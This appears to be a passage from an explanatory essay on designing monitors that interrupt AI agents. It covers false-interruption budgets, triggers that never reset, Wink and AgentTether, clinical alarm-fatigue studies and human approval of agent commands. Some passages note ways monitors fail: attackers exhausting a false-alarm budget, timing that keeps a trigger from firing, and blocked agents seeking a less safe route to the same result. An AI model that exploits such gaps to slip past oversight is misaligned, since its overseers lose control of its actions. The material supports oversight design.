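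Two of the test runs reached the threshold at exactly that point, with identical evidence at every step. In one, the agent kept retrying an edit to text that wasn't in the file, and it would have failed. In the other, the agent had changed the default file permissions at step 19, as the task required, and would have succeeded. One of the rules still firing in the successful run required at least two tool errors in the first 20 steps. Once an agent has made those errors, that condition stays true whatever the agent does later, but the evidence can fall only if the rules can stop firing.

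### What the guarantees exclude

All these guarantees depend on future sound runs resembling past ones. The usual assumption is exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new runs together wouldn't change their statistical pattern. A new model, an added tool or a different mix of tasks can violate this assumption, so the designer has to calibrate again after each change. Chen and colleagues assume exchangeability only among runs with the same outcome, so their guarantee still holds if only the failure rate changes. They also assume that leaving one run out of the training data would barely change how the monitor behaves.

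A rule can exceed its budget even when the data match. Schirmer and colleagues found that one version of E-valuator exceeded budgets of 5% and 10% with one of their two models. Sadhuka and colleagues had seen similar failures when they applied a threshold of 1/α to evidence estimated from data, and attributed them to errors in the estimates. Setting the threshold from the highest evidence values in past sound runs avoids that problem.

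Deliberate attacks are a more serious exclusion. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) derives a false-alarm bound that doesn't require events to be independent, but the bound applies only when nobody is attacking the system and the rate of suspicious events stays below a reference set in advance. Someone could get sound runs stopped by feeding the agent harmless material that looks suspicious until the budget is used up.

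The guarantees are also averages over all sound runs. A monitor that interrupts 5% of sound runs overall might interrupt half of those on one unusual kind of task, and a designer will notice only by counting false interruptions separately for each kind. The guarantees cover only the first interruption in a run, because after a warning the agent works from a record unlike any in the calibration data. They also don't ensure that the monitor catches any errors, since a monitor that never interrupts would stay within any budget.

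### Triggers that never reset

A blood-oxygen alarm stops when the patient's oxygen rises again. Some agent monitors track a quantity that has no similar way to fall. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026) tested one that models how a human developer would feel in the agent's place. Each action and its result update 18 simulated emotions, and one trigger fires whenever frustration is at least 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

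Modgil replayed five debugging runs of 28 to 59 actions. In every run, the frustration score rose above 0.7 between actions 12 and 21 and stayed above it to the end. Three triggers of this type fired on 39% to 83% of all actions, which was too often to show when to intervene. Modgil's first explanation was that the agents showed no sign of recovering from difficulty.

An erratum in the paper's second version attributes the effect to the monitor itself. Frustration was supposed to fade over time, but the software recorded zero time between actions, so it never did. None of the eight rules that turned actions into emotions could lower frustration either. The agents used language that suggested recovery on 21 of 218 steps, by a simple word-based count, but this had no effect on the monitor. The reported firing rates are still accurate, but they describe a counter that could only go up.

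Making the fading work did not fix the trigger. In *Bistable by Construction*, Modgil (2026) replayed 20 runs with different intervals between actions and a frustration level whose excess halves every 150 seconds. With one second between actions, the trigger became a constant alarm in all 20 runs. With 60 seconds, frustration crossed the threshold in one run, and with 150 seconds, in none. The agent's behavior in each run was the same at every interval. A slower server, or a person who has to approve each action, could therefore stop such a monitor from triggering even with its settings unchanged.

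Measuring by steps instead of seconds removes the dependence on speed. A trigger that added up errors per step fired at the same points whatever the interval, though it still fired often. To limit repeated firing, Modgil had a trigger fire only when frustration rose past 0.7, and not again until it had dropped below 0.5. This version fired zero to three times per run in every condition. In a live run of 32 actions, frustration was above the threshold on 25, but the trigger fired only once. Having fewer alarms helps because people respond less to frequent ones, but the remaining alarms may still come at the wrong moments.

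### Disagreement about the right moment

Modgil also tried to establish the right moments to intervene. Three trained annotators read one 56-action run and marked each action where they thought someone should make the agent pause, reflect or clarify what it was unsure of. They followed the same written instructions, including one to intervene only as an exception.

The three annotators flagged 8, 6 and 15 of the 56 actions. No action was flagged by all three, and only six were flagged by two. Their agreement on where to intervene, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.047, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers who use the measure usually want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions. The two annotators who agreed most reached 0.349 on a similar scale for pairs, and another pair agreed less than expected by chance. Modgil discarded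 one annotator's first attempt, which marked 53 of the 56 actions as needing clarification, and explained the task again.

All these agreement figures come from a single trajectory. Agreement might be very different with three other annotators or on a run with an obvious disaster. The result is a reason to doubt timing labels until someone has checked their reliability, but we can't infer from it how much people disagree in general.

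The agent in that run went on to fix the bug. Together, the annotators had flagged 23 different actions, and if the agent needed no help, stopping it at any of them would have been a false interruption. The annotators were judging whether the work looked troubled, and an agent can succeed after running into trouble. Intervening might still have saved it some effort.

Language models did no better at finding the moments to intervene. Modgil gave three of them the annotators' instructions and asked about each action, with either the three preceding thoughts or the whole run so far. GPT-5.4-mini never flagged anything. GPT-5.4 flagged at most 3.6% of actions for any one type of intervention with the short context, and 14% to 32% with the full record. A Claude model flagged 7% to 32%. The best match with the main annotator had an F1 score of 0.22. F1 combines the share of flags that are right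 with the share of targets found, and a perfect match scores 1. An earlier test of the same model with the same setup scored 0.55, with 6 flags instead of 13. The annotator had flagged only eight actions, so one or two lucky matches change the score a great deal.

Sadhuka's and Chen's methods both use whether the run succeeded as their target, which is more reliable than an annotator's sense of timing. But a run's outcome doesn't show whether help would have worked, and Zhang and colleagues found the same problem with risk scores. Better calibration did not solve this problem. Rescaling a monitor's confidence scores cut the average calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve its choices about when to intervene.

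### Choosing and dividing the budget

The break-even calculation puts a ceiling on the budget. With *p* as the failure rate and *r* as the recovery rate, as before, and *s* as the share of interrupted sound runs that the interruption spoils, the monitor gains more runs than it loses when

budget < p r / ((1 − p) s)

In the earlier example, the monitor rescued 18% of failing runs and spoiled 40% of the sound runs it interrupted. At those rates, the ceiling on false interruptions is about 11% of sound runs for an agent that fails 20% of the time. For an agent that fails 2% of the time, it is about 0.9%, or roughly 0.02% per step over 50 independent steps. A budget of 5% would be well below the ceiling for the first agent but harmful for the second. The budget should be lower than the ceiling because even interruptions that don't spoil a run take time.

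Several monitors on the same agent have to share one budget for false interruptions. If five monitors each interrupt 5% of sound runs, together they interrupt about 23% if their mistakes are independent, and up to 25% if their mistakes never fall on the same run.

Different interventions should also have different limits on false alarms. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a method for filtering phishing emails, clears each message automatically, sends it to an analyst, passes it to a specialist or blocks it. For each of these four levels, it limits the share of legitimate messages that reach that level or a stricter one. In a test where 2% of emails were phishing, its calibration reduced false positives from 83 to 58 per 10,000 emails. The 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 10 to 43 per 10,000, so the improvement could be small.

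For an agent, the designer might let 5% of runs with nothing wrong receive any intervention, 1% wait for a person's approval, and 0.1% be stopped completely. The scores have to be fine enough to separate these levels. *ConformalGuard* found that calibration had almost no effect at low false-positive rates when a language model gave only a few distinct scores, because there was no cutoff between them to choose. Averaging several answers from the model gave finer scores and a better trade-off.

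The strictest limit also requires the most data. With the same 5% risk of an unlucky sample, Sadhuka's formula requires 2,995 sound runs to calibrate a 0.1% limit on full stops, about 50 times as many as for the 5% limit on interventions of any kind.

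## Choosing the form of the interruption

A false interruption does almost no harm if it adds a line to a log, but a great deal if it ends a long run. The designer therefore has to choose what the monitor does after it flags something. The table lists seven forms of interruption, roughly from least to most disruptive.

| Form | What happens | What it can prevent | Cost of a false one |
|---|---|---|---|
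| Silent log | The monitor records its verdict for someone to read later | The same mistake in later runs | The reader's time |
| Optional note | The recipient can open the monitor's comment or ignore it | Mistakes the recipient already suspects | Almost nothing |
| Message in the agent's context | The agent receives a warning and carries on | Loops, misused tools, drift from the request | The agent may abandon sound reasoning |
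| Forced acknowledgment | The recipient must answer the warning before continuing | Mistakes the recipient would otherwise overlook | An extra step, and pressure to change a good plan |
| Pause for a person | The agent waits until someone approves or refuses | An irreversible action, if the person judges it correctly | Waiting time and the person's attention |
| Rollback | The system undoes the last action and the agent tries again | The spread of a reversible mistake | Sound work, and sometimes the whole run |
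| Full stop | The run ends | All further harm from the run | The whole run, plus any damage from half-finished work |

The order is approximate, because undoing one file edit takes a second, while a pause on a Friday evening may last until Monday. A block on a single action, like those in Claude Code, falls between a forced acknowledgment and a pause, because the agent can't go ahead as planned but can look for another way to do the task.

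A person can leave a notification unopened, but an agent processes any text that reaches its context. A note is therefore optional for an agent only if the agent has to request it, for example by calling a tool that returns the monitor's opinion. An agent that doesn't suspect a mistake has little reason to do so.

### Interruptions and nurses' errors

Interruptions may cause new errors whatever their purpose. *Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity of medication administration* (2010) describes an observational study of 98 nurses preparing and giving 4,271 medications at two teaching hospitals in Sydney. At least one clinical error, such as a wrong dose, occurred in 25.3% of administrations without interruptions and 38.9% of those with three. Clinical errors rose by 12.7% with each interruption. The estimated risk of a major error was 2.3% with no interruptions and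 4.7% with four, and experienced nurses were no safer than others.

Some of the link between interruptions and errors may reflect difficult cases, since a patient on complicated drugs may bring more of both. *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration* gives better evidence of cause, because it compared the same tasks with and without interruptions in a simulated chemotherapy clinic. It also tested safeguards, which helped, although more than half of the interrupted nurses still made errors on each of two tasks. When nurses were interrupted while checking the volume in a syringe, 16 of 18 made errors without the safeguards and 11 of 19 with them. When they were interrupted while programming a pump, 17 of 18 made errors without the safeguards and 11 of 19 with them.

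Berdot, Vilfaillot and colleagues (2021) ran a larger trial in French hospitals, reported in *Effectiveness of a ‘do not interrupt’ vest intervention to reduce medication errors*. They compared 14 hospital units where nurses wore a vest asking people not to interrupt with 15 units where they didn't. The error rate was 7.09% with the vests and 6.23% without, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.192). The vests had no clear effect on interruptions either, and interrupted doses were no more likely to contain an error. The researchers designed the trial to detect a 45% fall in errors, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

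Interrupting nurses therefore plausibly causes harm, but the size of that harm is uncertain, and it may not carry over to agents. The French trial counted phone calls, noise and questions from relatives as interruptions, and these can make a nurse lose track of a dose. An agent still has the record of its steps after an interruption. The greater risk for an agent is that it will act on a bad message, and clinical alerts are a better comparison for that risk.

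### Kidney alerts that did not help patients

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of the kidneys' ability to filter blood. It has no symptoms of its own, and clinicians often miss it. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested whether alerting them would help. Software at six American hospitals detected the condition from blood tests in 6,030 patients and randomly assigned each patient to alerts or usual care. In the alert group, a pop-up appeared whenever someone who could write orders opened the patient's record. Agreeing or disagreeing with the diagnosis silenced the pop-up for 48 hours, but only for the person who responded. For the usual-care group, the software logged the alerts without showing them. Including those hidden alerts, it generated 226,316, or about 38 per patient.

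The alerts slightly changed what clinicians did. Clinicians recorded the injury for 70.0% of patients with alerts and 63.0% of those without, and ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% and 34.8%, respectively. But patients with alerts did no better. Within 14 days, 21.3% of them had a worsening injury, received dialysis or died, compared with 20.9% of those without alerts.

At the two non-teaching hospitals, which had 765 of the patients, 15.6% of those with alerts died, compared with 8.6% of those without. At the four teaching hospitals, slightly fewer patients died with alerts than without, so the overall death rate was 8.9% in both groups.

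Wilson and colleagues could not explain the extra deaths. Additional fluids, the type of clinician who received the alert, and the number of other alerts did not account for them. They suggest that the pop-ups may have distracted clinicians from more important care, or made them feel they had to act when the patient didn't need it. Larger hospitals may also have had other safeguards against a bad response. Chance would seldom produce such a gap (p = 0.003), but the researchers divided the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing that results varied, which makes a striking difference easier to find. They treat the possible link between the alerts and the deaths as a hypothesis for further study. The trial had gone ahead without patients' consent partly because an alert seemed unlikely to affect their welfare.

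One weakness of this alert was that it flagged a problem without specifying what to change for that patient. In a later randomized trial with more than 5,000 participants, the alerts went to clinicians whose patients were taking drugs that could worsen the injury. Zoler (2022), in *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression*, reports that clinicians stopped significantly more of these drugs and that one subgroup of patients had better outcomes. A benefit in one subgroup is weaker evidence than an overall benefit, but this alert at least led to a relevant change in treatment.

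*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. It found that alerts were associated with less worsening of the injury but no reduction in deaths. Patients with alerts also received more dialysis and more visits from kidney specialists, which could mean better care or overtreatment.

Whether alerts appear to help patients seems to depend partly on how the study was designed. According to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, 7 of 10 earlier nonrandomized trials reported better outcomes for patients, while three randomized trials suggested less benefit and possible harm. *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle* reports fewer deaths after a hospital introduced an alert along with a set of recommended treatments, but also notes that the later patients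 may have had milder injuries. A designer who turns on a monitor and compares this month's agent runs with last month's can likewise credit the monitor with an improvement that came from easier tasks.

Dubey's experiment with agents also favors specific messages, since rollback rescued far more runs when the agent learned which check it had failed.

### A hard stop that delayed treatment

A hard stop gets more compliance than a warning. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomized trial of a hard stop at two Philadelphia hospitals. Patients who take warfarin, which prevents blood clots, are much more likely to bleed if they also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. When a clinician ordered one drug for a patient already taking the other, the software refused the order. The clinician could then call the pharmacy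 or state that the antibiotic was needed to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. In the control group, pharmacists phoned clinicians about the risk, as they had before.

The trial included almost 2,000 clinicians. Those who met the hard stop gave up the order, at least for the next ten minutes, after 57% of 194 alerts. In the control group, where the software only logged the alerts, clinicians did so after 13.5% of 148. At the control group's rate, clinicians in the hard-stop group would have given up about 26 orders instead of 111.

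But the hard stop also held up treatment that four patients needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not receive it as a preventive treatment. The other two went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. The alert explained how to get the antibiotic in an urgent case, but not how to order warfarin for a patient who had to stay on the antibiotic. The researchers found no infection or clot caused by the delays. Even so, the hospital's ethics board ended the trial early, though it had at first doubted whether denying the control group the alert was ethical.

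The hard stop delayed treatment for four of the 52 patients it affected, or about one in 13. Getting clinicians to give up about 85 more orders may have justified these delays, but that depends on how many of the orders would have led to serious bleeding, which the trial did not establish. Strom later said in HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good?* that hard alerts "should be used extremely judiciously", where there is no alternative. His example was a doctor prescribing isotretinoin, which causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman.

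For an agent, the equivalent is to block a few actions that are almost never right, such as deleting a live database that has no backup. The block also needs a quick override for the exceptions. If the agent sees only that its action was blocked, it may give up on a legitimate task or look for a less safe way to get the same result.

### Three colors in AI Consult

AI Consult, the tool that reviews clinicians' notes in Nairobi, uses three forms of alert. A green checkmark means it has found no concerns. The clinician can open or ignore a yellow ringing bell, but must acknowledge a red pop-up before continuing. Even then, they can leave the decision unchanged.

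The first design had only the red pop-ups. Korom and colleagues explain that Penda Health added yellow because many problems were worth mentioning but not worth an interruption. It added green because clinicians were waiting to see whether a warning would appear. A monitor that finds no problems can still slow people down if they don't know it has finished checking.

Penda took several attempts to set the boundary between yellow and red. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and blood pressure, warranted red because a clinician can't choose tests or make a diagnosis safely without them. Incomplete patient histories also triggered red at first. These alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required clinicians to change how they took notes, so Penda relaxed the rule. Testing also revealed the loop mentioned earlier, in which acknowledging one red pop-up could set off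 another.

Red alerts remained common, though the share of visits with one fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Clinicians also didn't always act on the pop-ups they acknowledged. In the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts left serious problems unresolved only slightly less often than colleagues whose alerts the software had hidden. That rate fell substantially after Penda introduced coaching and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers.

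Clinicians with the tool made fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The study compared the whole tool with no tool, so we don't know how much the colors contributed.

A graded monitor for an agent needs a separate cutoff for each form. Suppose a message prevents half of the harm in harmful runs and spoils 5% of sound ones, while a full stop prevents all the harm but loses every sound run it ends. Let *q* be the chance that a flagged run will do harm, and *H* the size of that harm, measured in lost runs. A message is better than doing nothing when

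0.5 q H > 0.05 (1 − q)

and a full stop is better than a message when

0.5 q H > 0.95 (1 − q)

If the harm equals one lost run, the monitor should do nothing below a 9% chance of harm, send a message between 9% and 66%, and stop the run above 66%. If the harm equals 100 lost runs, the cutoffs fall to about 0.1% and 1.9%. The middle range exists because a mistaken message does much less damage than a mistaken stop.

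### Corrective messages in Wink

The system in *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses messages of this kind to correct coding agents at Meta. The researchers first studied about 43,000 sessions with the company's programmers and found that about 29% contained at least one of three problems: departures from the user's instructions, repetitive loops, and repeated errors in calling tools.

Wink reviews the record at fixed intervals while the agent keeps working. If it finds a problem, it adds a short list of dos and don'ts after one of the agent's next actions. In one session, the user had asked for a thorough review with a particular tool, but the agent began gathering the code changes by hand. Wink added a reminder of the instruction, and the agent then ran the tool.

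The agent recovered in 90.9% of the 5,194 sessions in which Wink intervened once. The recovery rate was highest for loops (94.3%) and lowest for departures from instructions (87.8%). When Wink intervened more than once, the agent recovered in about 80% of sessions.

These figures are less impressive than they look. "Recovered" means that a language model read the next 15 steps and judged that the problem had not returned and the agent was making progress, so the agent may still have failed the task. When the researchers checked some of these judgments by hand, about 86% of the reported recoveries were real. If the same is true of the rest, the recovery rate is nearer 78%, plus any recoveries the model missed. Some of these agents would also have recovered without help, as the desktop agents in Duan's study did after more than half of their errors.

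A live experiment is stronger evidence that the messages helped. For 15 days, Nanda and colleagues turned Wink on for half of the company's traffic and off for the other half. With Wink on, there were significantly fewer tool errors, the agents used fewer tokens per session, and engineers had to step in less often. None of these measures counts correctly finished tasks, but the drop in interventions suggests that the messages saved engineers some work.

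The programmers do not see Wink's messages. This spares them an interruption, but if a mistaken message sends the agent off course, they cannot tell why. A visible log of the messages would solve that without interrupting anyone.

### Check, decide and inject in AgentTether

After a run fails, AgentTether diagnoses what went wrong and gives the agent written guidance for another attempt. It can also intervene during that attempt, in three stages.

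1. **Check.** After a tool has run, or after the agent has written a reply, the monitor looks for repeated identical calls, drift from the task, unexpected destructive actions and guidance that the agent has not followed.
2. **Decide.** The monitor needs specific evidence of a problem before it intervenes. It leaves a gap between interventions, avoids repeating the same reminder and chooses the least disruptive response. Once the agent has made all the expected corrections, the monitor stops intervening.
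3. **Inject.** The monitor usually adds its correction to the result of the tool call. If the agent is about to finish too early or go off course in a reply, the monitor inserts a message in the user's place and sends the agent back to work.

The argument for intervening during the second attempt is that agents stop following the guidance. In 173 such attempts, 71% of agents had followed every instruction through step 5, but fewer than half had done so through step 13. *AgentTether* attributes this to guidance losing its influence as the record grows. But an agent that broke one instruction counted as disobedient from then on, so the share could only fall. A constant 5% chance of breaking an instruction at each step would also bring the share to about half by step 13. The figures show that one message at the start is often not enough, but they don't show that its influence fades as the attempt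 goes on.

The researchers tested the system on simulated customer-service tasks that an agent built on Qwen3.7-max had failed. Each method had up to three more attempts. The table shows how many tasks succeeded.

| Type of task | Initially failed | Retries without help | Guidance between attempts | Guidance plus intervention during attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 26 | 23 | 24 | 25 |
| Airline | 14 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
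| Banking | 83 | 22 | 39 | 49 |
| Total | 123 | 53 | 74 | 85 |

Reviewing the finished run helped more than intervening during it. Guidance between attempts repaired 21 more tasks than plain retries, and adding intervention during the attempts repaired another 11. Almost all of the gain from intervention came from banking, where tasks are long and have strict rules. With GPT-5.4 as the agent, guidance alone repaired 52 of 86 failed banking tasks, and adding intervention raised this to 56.

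On the Qwen banking tasks, intervention recovered 13 of the 44 tasks that failed with guidance alone (a recovery rate of about 30%) and disrupted 3 of the 39 that succeeded (a disruption rate of about 8%). At these rates, the break-even failure rate is about 21%, well below the 53% of tasks that failed with guidance alone. On airline tasks, intervention recovered two and disrupted two. All these counts include some ordinary variation between attempts.

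The three banking tasks lost with intervention averaged 29.3 interventions each, compared with 11.3 for the 13 it rescued. In the lost tasks, the monitor kept warning the agent about an action it was supposed to take, and the agent may have kept revising its plan instead of going ahead. A task that is already going badly will also trigger more warnings, so the interventions may not have caused all three failures. Still, it would be sensible to limit the total number of warnings about any one action, as well as spacing them out.

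Intervention also increased the average time per task from 13.5 to 15.6 minutes. The test included only tasks that had already failed once, so it provides little evidence about harm to agents that are doing well. It also relied on a benchmark to check whether each attempt had succeeded, which a designer often can't do so easily.

### Interrupting a model while it reasons

Some models reason at length before they act, so a message can arrive while the model is still working out what to do. *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) tests two kinds of interruption. In one, the user asks for a faster answer. In the other, the user changes the task or supplies new information, for example by altering a programming problem's starter code or adding a constraint. The tasks come from standard sets of mathematics and programming problems.

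The experiments vary the timing of the interruption and distinguish between a user message and a control signal inserted directly into the model's reasoning. A monitor's designer can also choose between these forms, and the choice matters because a model may treat the same words differently depending on where they appear. Because every update in the experiments is useful to the model, they cannot measure the harm done by a false warning. Vasudev's experiments, where warnings and rollbacks drew agents away from correct answers, are a closer guide to that harm. A designer's own test should include some deliberately mistaken warnings, delivered in the same place and at the same points as real ones.

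### Ending the run

A full stop is the only form that doesn't depend on how the agent responds. Suppose a central system can cut off an agent's model within 35 seconds of a halt order. An agent that acts every five seconds could take about seven more actions in that time. The cutoff is fast enough to limit an attack that develops over hours, but too slow to prevent a single payment or deletion. Any delay in giving the order adds to the 35 seconds.

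Stopping can also do damage. If the agent converting customer records stops halfway through overwriting them, half will be in the old format and half in the new, and neither version of the software may be able to read them all. For tasks like this, the designer should decide in advance where the agent can stop safely and who will restore the backup if it has to stop anywhere else.

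## What repeated alarms do to the people who answer them

When a monitor pauses an agent for approval, the pause helps only if someone reads the request carefully. Hospital staff can become less attentive to alarms after hearing them repeatedly. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes a death that the press reported in 2010. The patient's monitor sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

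Alarm fatigue can have several causes, and the remedy depends on the cause. People may learn to distrust an alarm that is usually wrong, and more accurate alarms could restore their trust. They may face more alarms than they have time to judge, and fewer alarms or more staff could relieve the overload. They may also be right to ignore an alarm, because they know the patient and can tell that no action is needed. In that case, making nurses respond faster would only take time away from other patients.

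### Bedside alarms

Drew's team recorded every monitor alarm for 461 patients in five intensive care units in San Francisco over 31 days, about 2.56 million in total. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 audible alarms per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

Four nurse researchers checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms against the recordings and found that 88.8% were false. Even the alarm for a stopped heart was false two-thirds of the time. Movements such as brushing teeth could produce a signal that looked like a lethal rhythm. One patient accounted for 45% of the alarms checked, but even if all of those were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

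Many true alarms needed no treatment either. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, 168 alarms correctly detected ventricular tachycardia, an abnormally fast heart rhythm. Guidelines don't recommend drug treatment for episodes shorter than 30 seconds. Only 12 lasted that long, and all 12 were life-threatening. A nurse who ignored all 168 alarms would usually have been right, but would have missed the patients who most needed help.

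Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not time the responses. *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* describes a study at a children's hospital in Philadelphia that timed them. Researchers filmed 36 nurses caring for 40 children. When an alarm that might signal danger sounded in a room with no staff present, the researchers timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in. They grouped the alarms by how many needless ones the same child's equipment had produced in the previous two hours. The table shows how many minutes passed before nurses had answered half and three-quarters of the alarms in each group.

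| Needless alarms in previous two hours | Intensive care, half answered | Intensive care, three-quarters answered | Ward, half answered | Ward, three-quarters answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 9.8 | 17.8 |
| 30–79 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 11.6 | 22.4 |
| 80 or more | 16.0 | 28.4 | 8.3 | 57.6 |

In intensive care, responses generally became slower. On the ward, the median hardly changed, but the slow responses became much slower. The bottom row includes only 27 alarms in intensive care and 58 on the ward, and the sample was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the children were. The nurses may also have judged the alarms well, since only 12.9% of alarms in intensive care and 1.0% on the ward needed action.

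A larger study at the same hospital, covering 551 hours of video of 100 children and 38 nurses, supports that possibility. Only 50 of 11,745 alarms needed action, according to HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms*. Nurses answered those 50 in under a minute on average but took several minutes to answer alarms in general, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* They responded fastest to alarms that signaled a lethal heart rhythm. They also responded faster when they had already answered an alarm from the same child.

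That result may make the nurses' judgment look better than it was. The earlier study counted an alarm as needing action if it led to treatment or should have. If the later study did the same, a brief problem that passed before a slow nurse arrived might not have counted as needing action. Some of the findings also fit fatigue, since responses slowed a little with each hour of a shift and nurses with less than a year's experience responded faster than their colleagues. Together, the two studies suggest that nurses both judge alarms well and tire of them, but neither result shows that a slow response harmed a child.

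It is unclear how much each cause contributes. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers have not agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue or established how strongly it depends on the number of alarms.

### Alerts that repeat

Prescribing software records every alert and response, which makes it easier to test explanations of alert fatigue. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tried to distinguish overload from desensitization, in which people stop noticing an alert because they have seen it so often. They analyzed 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,203 drug-safety alerts sent to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City.

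Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each extra reminder they received per visit. If clinicians with three reminders per visit accepted 20% of them, those with four would accept about 14%. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. The number of visits made no clear difference, so acceptance seems to depend more on the alerts and the complexity of each visit than on the length of the working day.

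If clinicians become desensitized to reminders, they should respond to a new one often at first and less over time. Ancker and colleagues found that pattern in only one of six new reminders, the one for flu vaccination. Responses to it probably declined because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Six reminders are too few to rule out desensitization, though. In an earlier study they cite, clinicians' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

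These figures compare different clinicians, so they don't prove that one clinician would accept more reminders if the software sent fewer. Ancker and colleagues also cite better evidence for overload, a randomized trial of public health messages. Each additional message per week reduced recipients' odds of remembering a message's content by 41%.

Clinicians rarely changed their minds when a rejected alert was repeated. After overriding a reminder once, they overrode 88% of its repeats, and for drug alerts they overrode 99.9%. A monitor that repeatedly asks a person about the same harmless action will probably get the same answer, while using up attention the person may need for another request.

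Across the studies that Ancker and colleagues reviewed, clinicians overrode 49–96% of alerts. Many overrides were justified, for example because the clinician had information about the patient that the software lacked, but others were followed by serious harm. The override rate includes both kinds, and telling them apart requires reading the patients' records, which was impractical for more than a million alerts.

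*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a recent review, includes a high override rate in its definition of alert fatigue, so a clinician who correctly dismisses useless alerts would count as fatigued. But some hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said they felt no fatigue from poor alerts because they had stopped relying on them. That may be a sensible response, but it means no one is paying attention when one of those alerts is right.

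### What reduced the number of alarms

Some of the alarms in San Francisco were easy to prevent. One patient had a lasting irregular heartbeat and a heart rate of 130 to 135, at or just above the hospital's default limit of 130. The monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. Drew and colleagues point out that the nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and changed the irregular-heartbeat alarm to a silent text message. The monitors also had a setting that helped them detect pacemakers, but staff had turned it on for only a third of the patients who needed it.

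Delaying alarms could remove many more of them. In the one San Francisco unit that used alarms for a possible shortage of blood to the heart, 91% of those alarms lasted a minute or less, although the standard definition of the problem requires at least a minute. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* found that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit ended within 30 seconds. A 30-second delay would have silenced most of them, but with the risk to real emergencies mentioned earlier.

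Removing irrelevant alerts seems to change how people treat the rest. In one hospital study that Ancker and colleagues describe, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital removed such alerts. Part of that fall is automatic, because the removed alerts were the ones pharmacists were most likely to override. Training had a modest effect in *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, where intensive care nurses responded effectively to 38.9% of alarms before receiving a manual and 46.9% afterwards.

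All these results concern alarms and responses, so they don't show that patients recovered better or died less often. The evidence for more elaborate remedies is also limited. The review of prescribing software found that ranking alerts by severity, requiring a reason for each override and suppressing alerts that a clinician usually rejects had shown promise only at single sites.

### People who approve agents' actions

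Users of coding agents are in much the same position as the nurses. Claude Code originally asked for approval before running a command or changing a file, and users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's first account of its classifier. By August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Most commands are safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They were more selective about the plans that the agent proposed, rejecting 39% of them.

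In Anthropic's test with paid testers, mentioned earlier, only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the planted dangerous command. Fatigue during the session can't explain most of these failures, since testers missed most of the commands even early on. The drop in refusals after 50 prompts may also overstate the effect of fatigue, because the comparison is between different people, and those who click quickly are more likely to get that far.

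Many prompts are hard to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most approval prompts in use show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, actions ran without anyone reviewing them, and in 31, the prompt did not make the effect on the files clear (some reports involved both problems). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves everything inside the script.

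Better approval prompts may help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) tested a display that restates what the user wanted and shows what the pending action would bring about. People who used it approved fewer unsafe actions and decided faster than people who saw the same evidence in a log. The sample was too small to give confidence in the difference in approvals.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions with little scrutiny. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that chance could explain. It was 70% among developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying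 practice and 43% among the others, and this difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much developers used agents. The developers were reporting their own habits, and they may not notice how quickly they approve actions.

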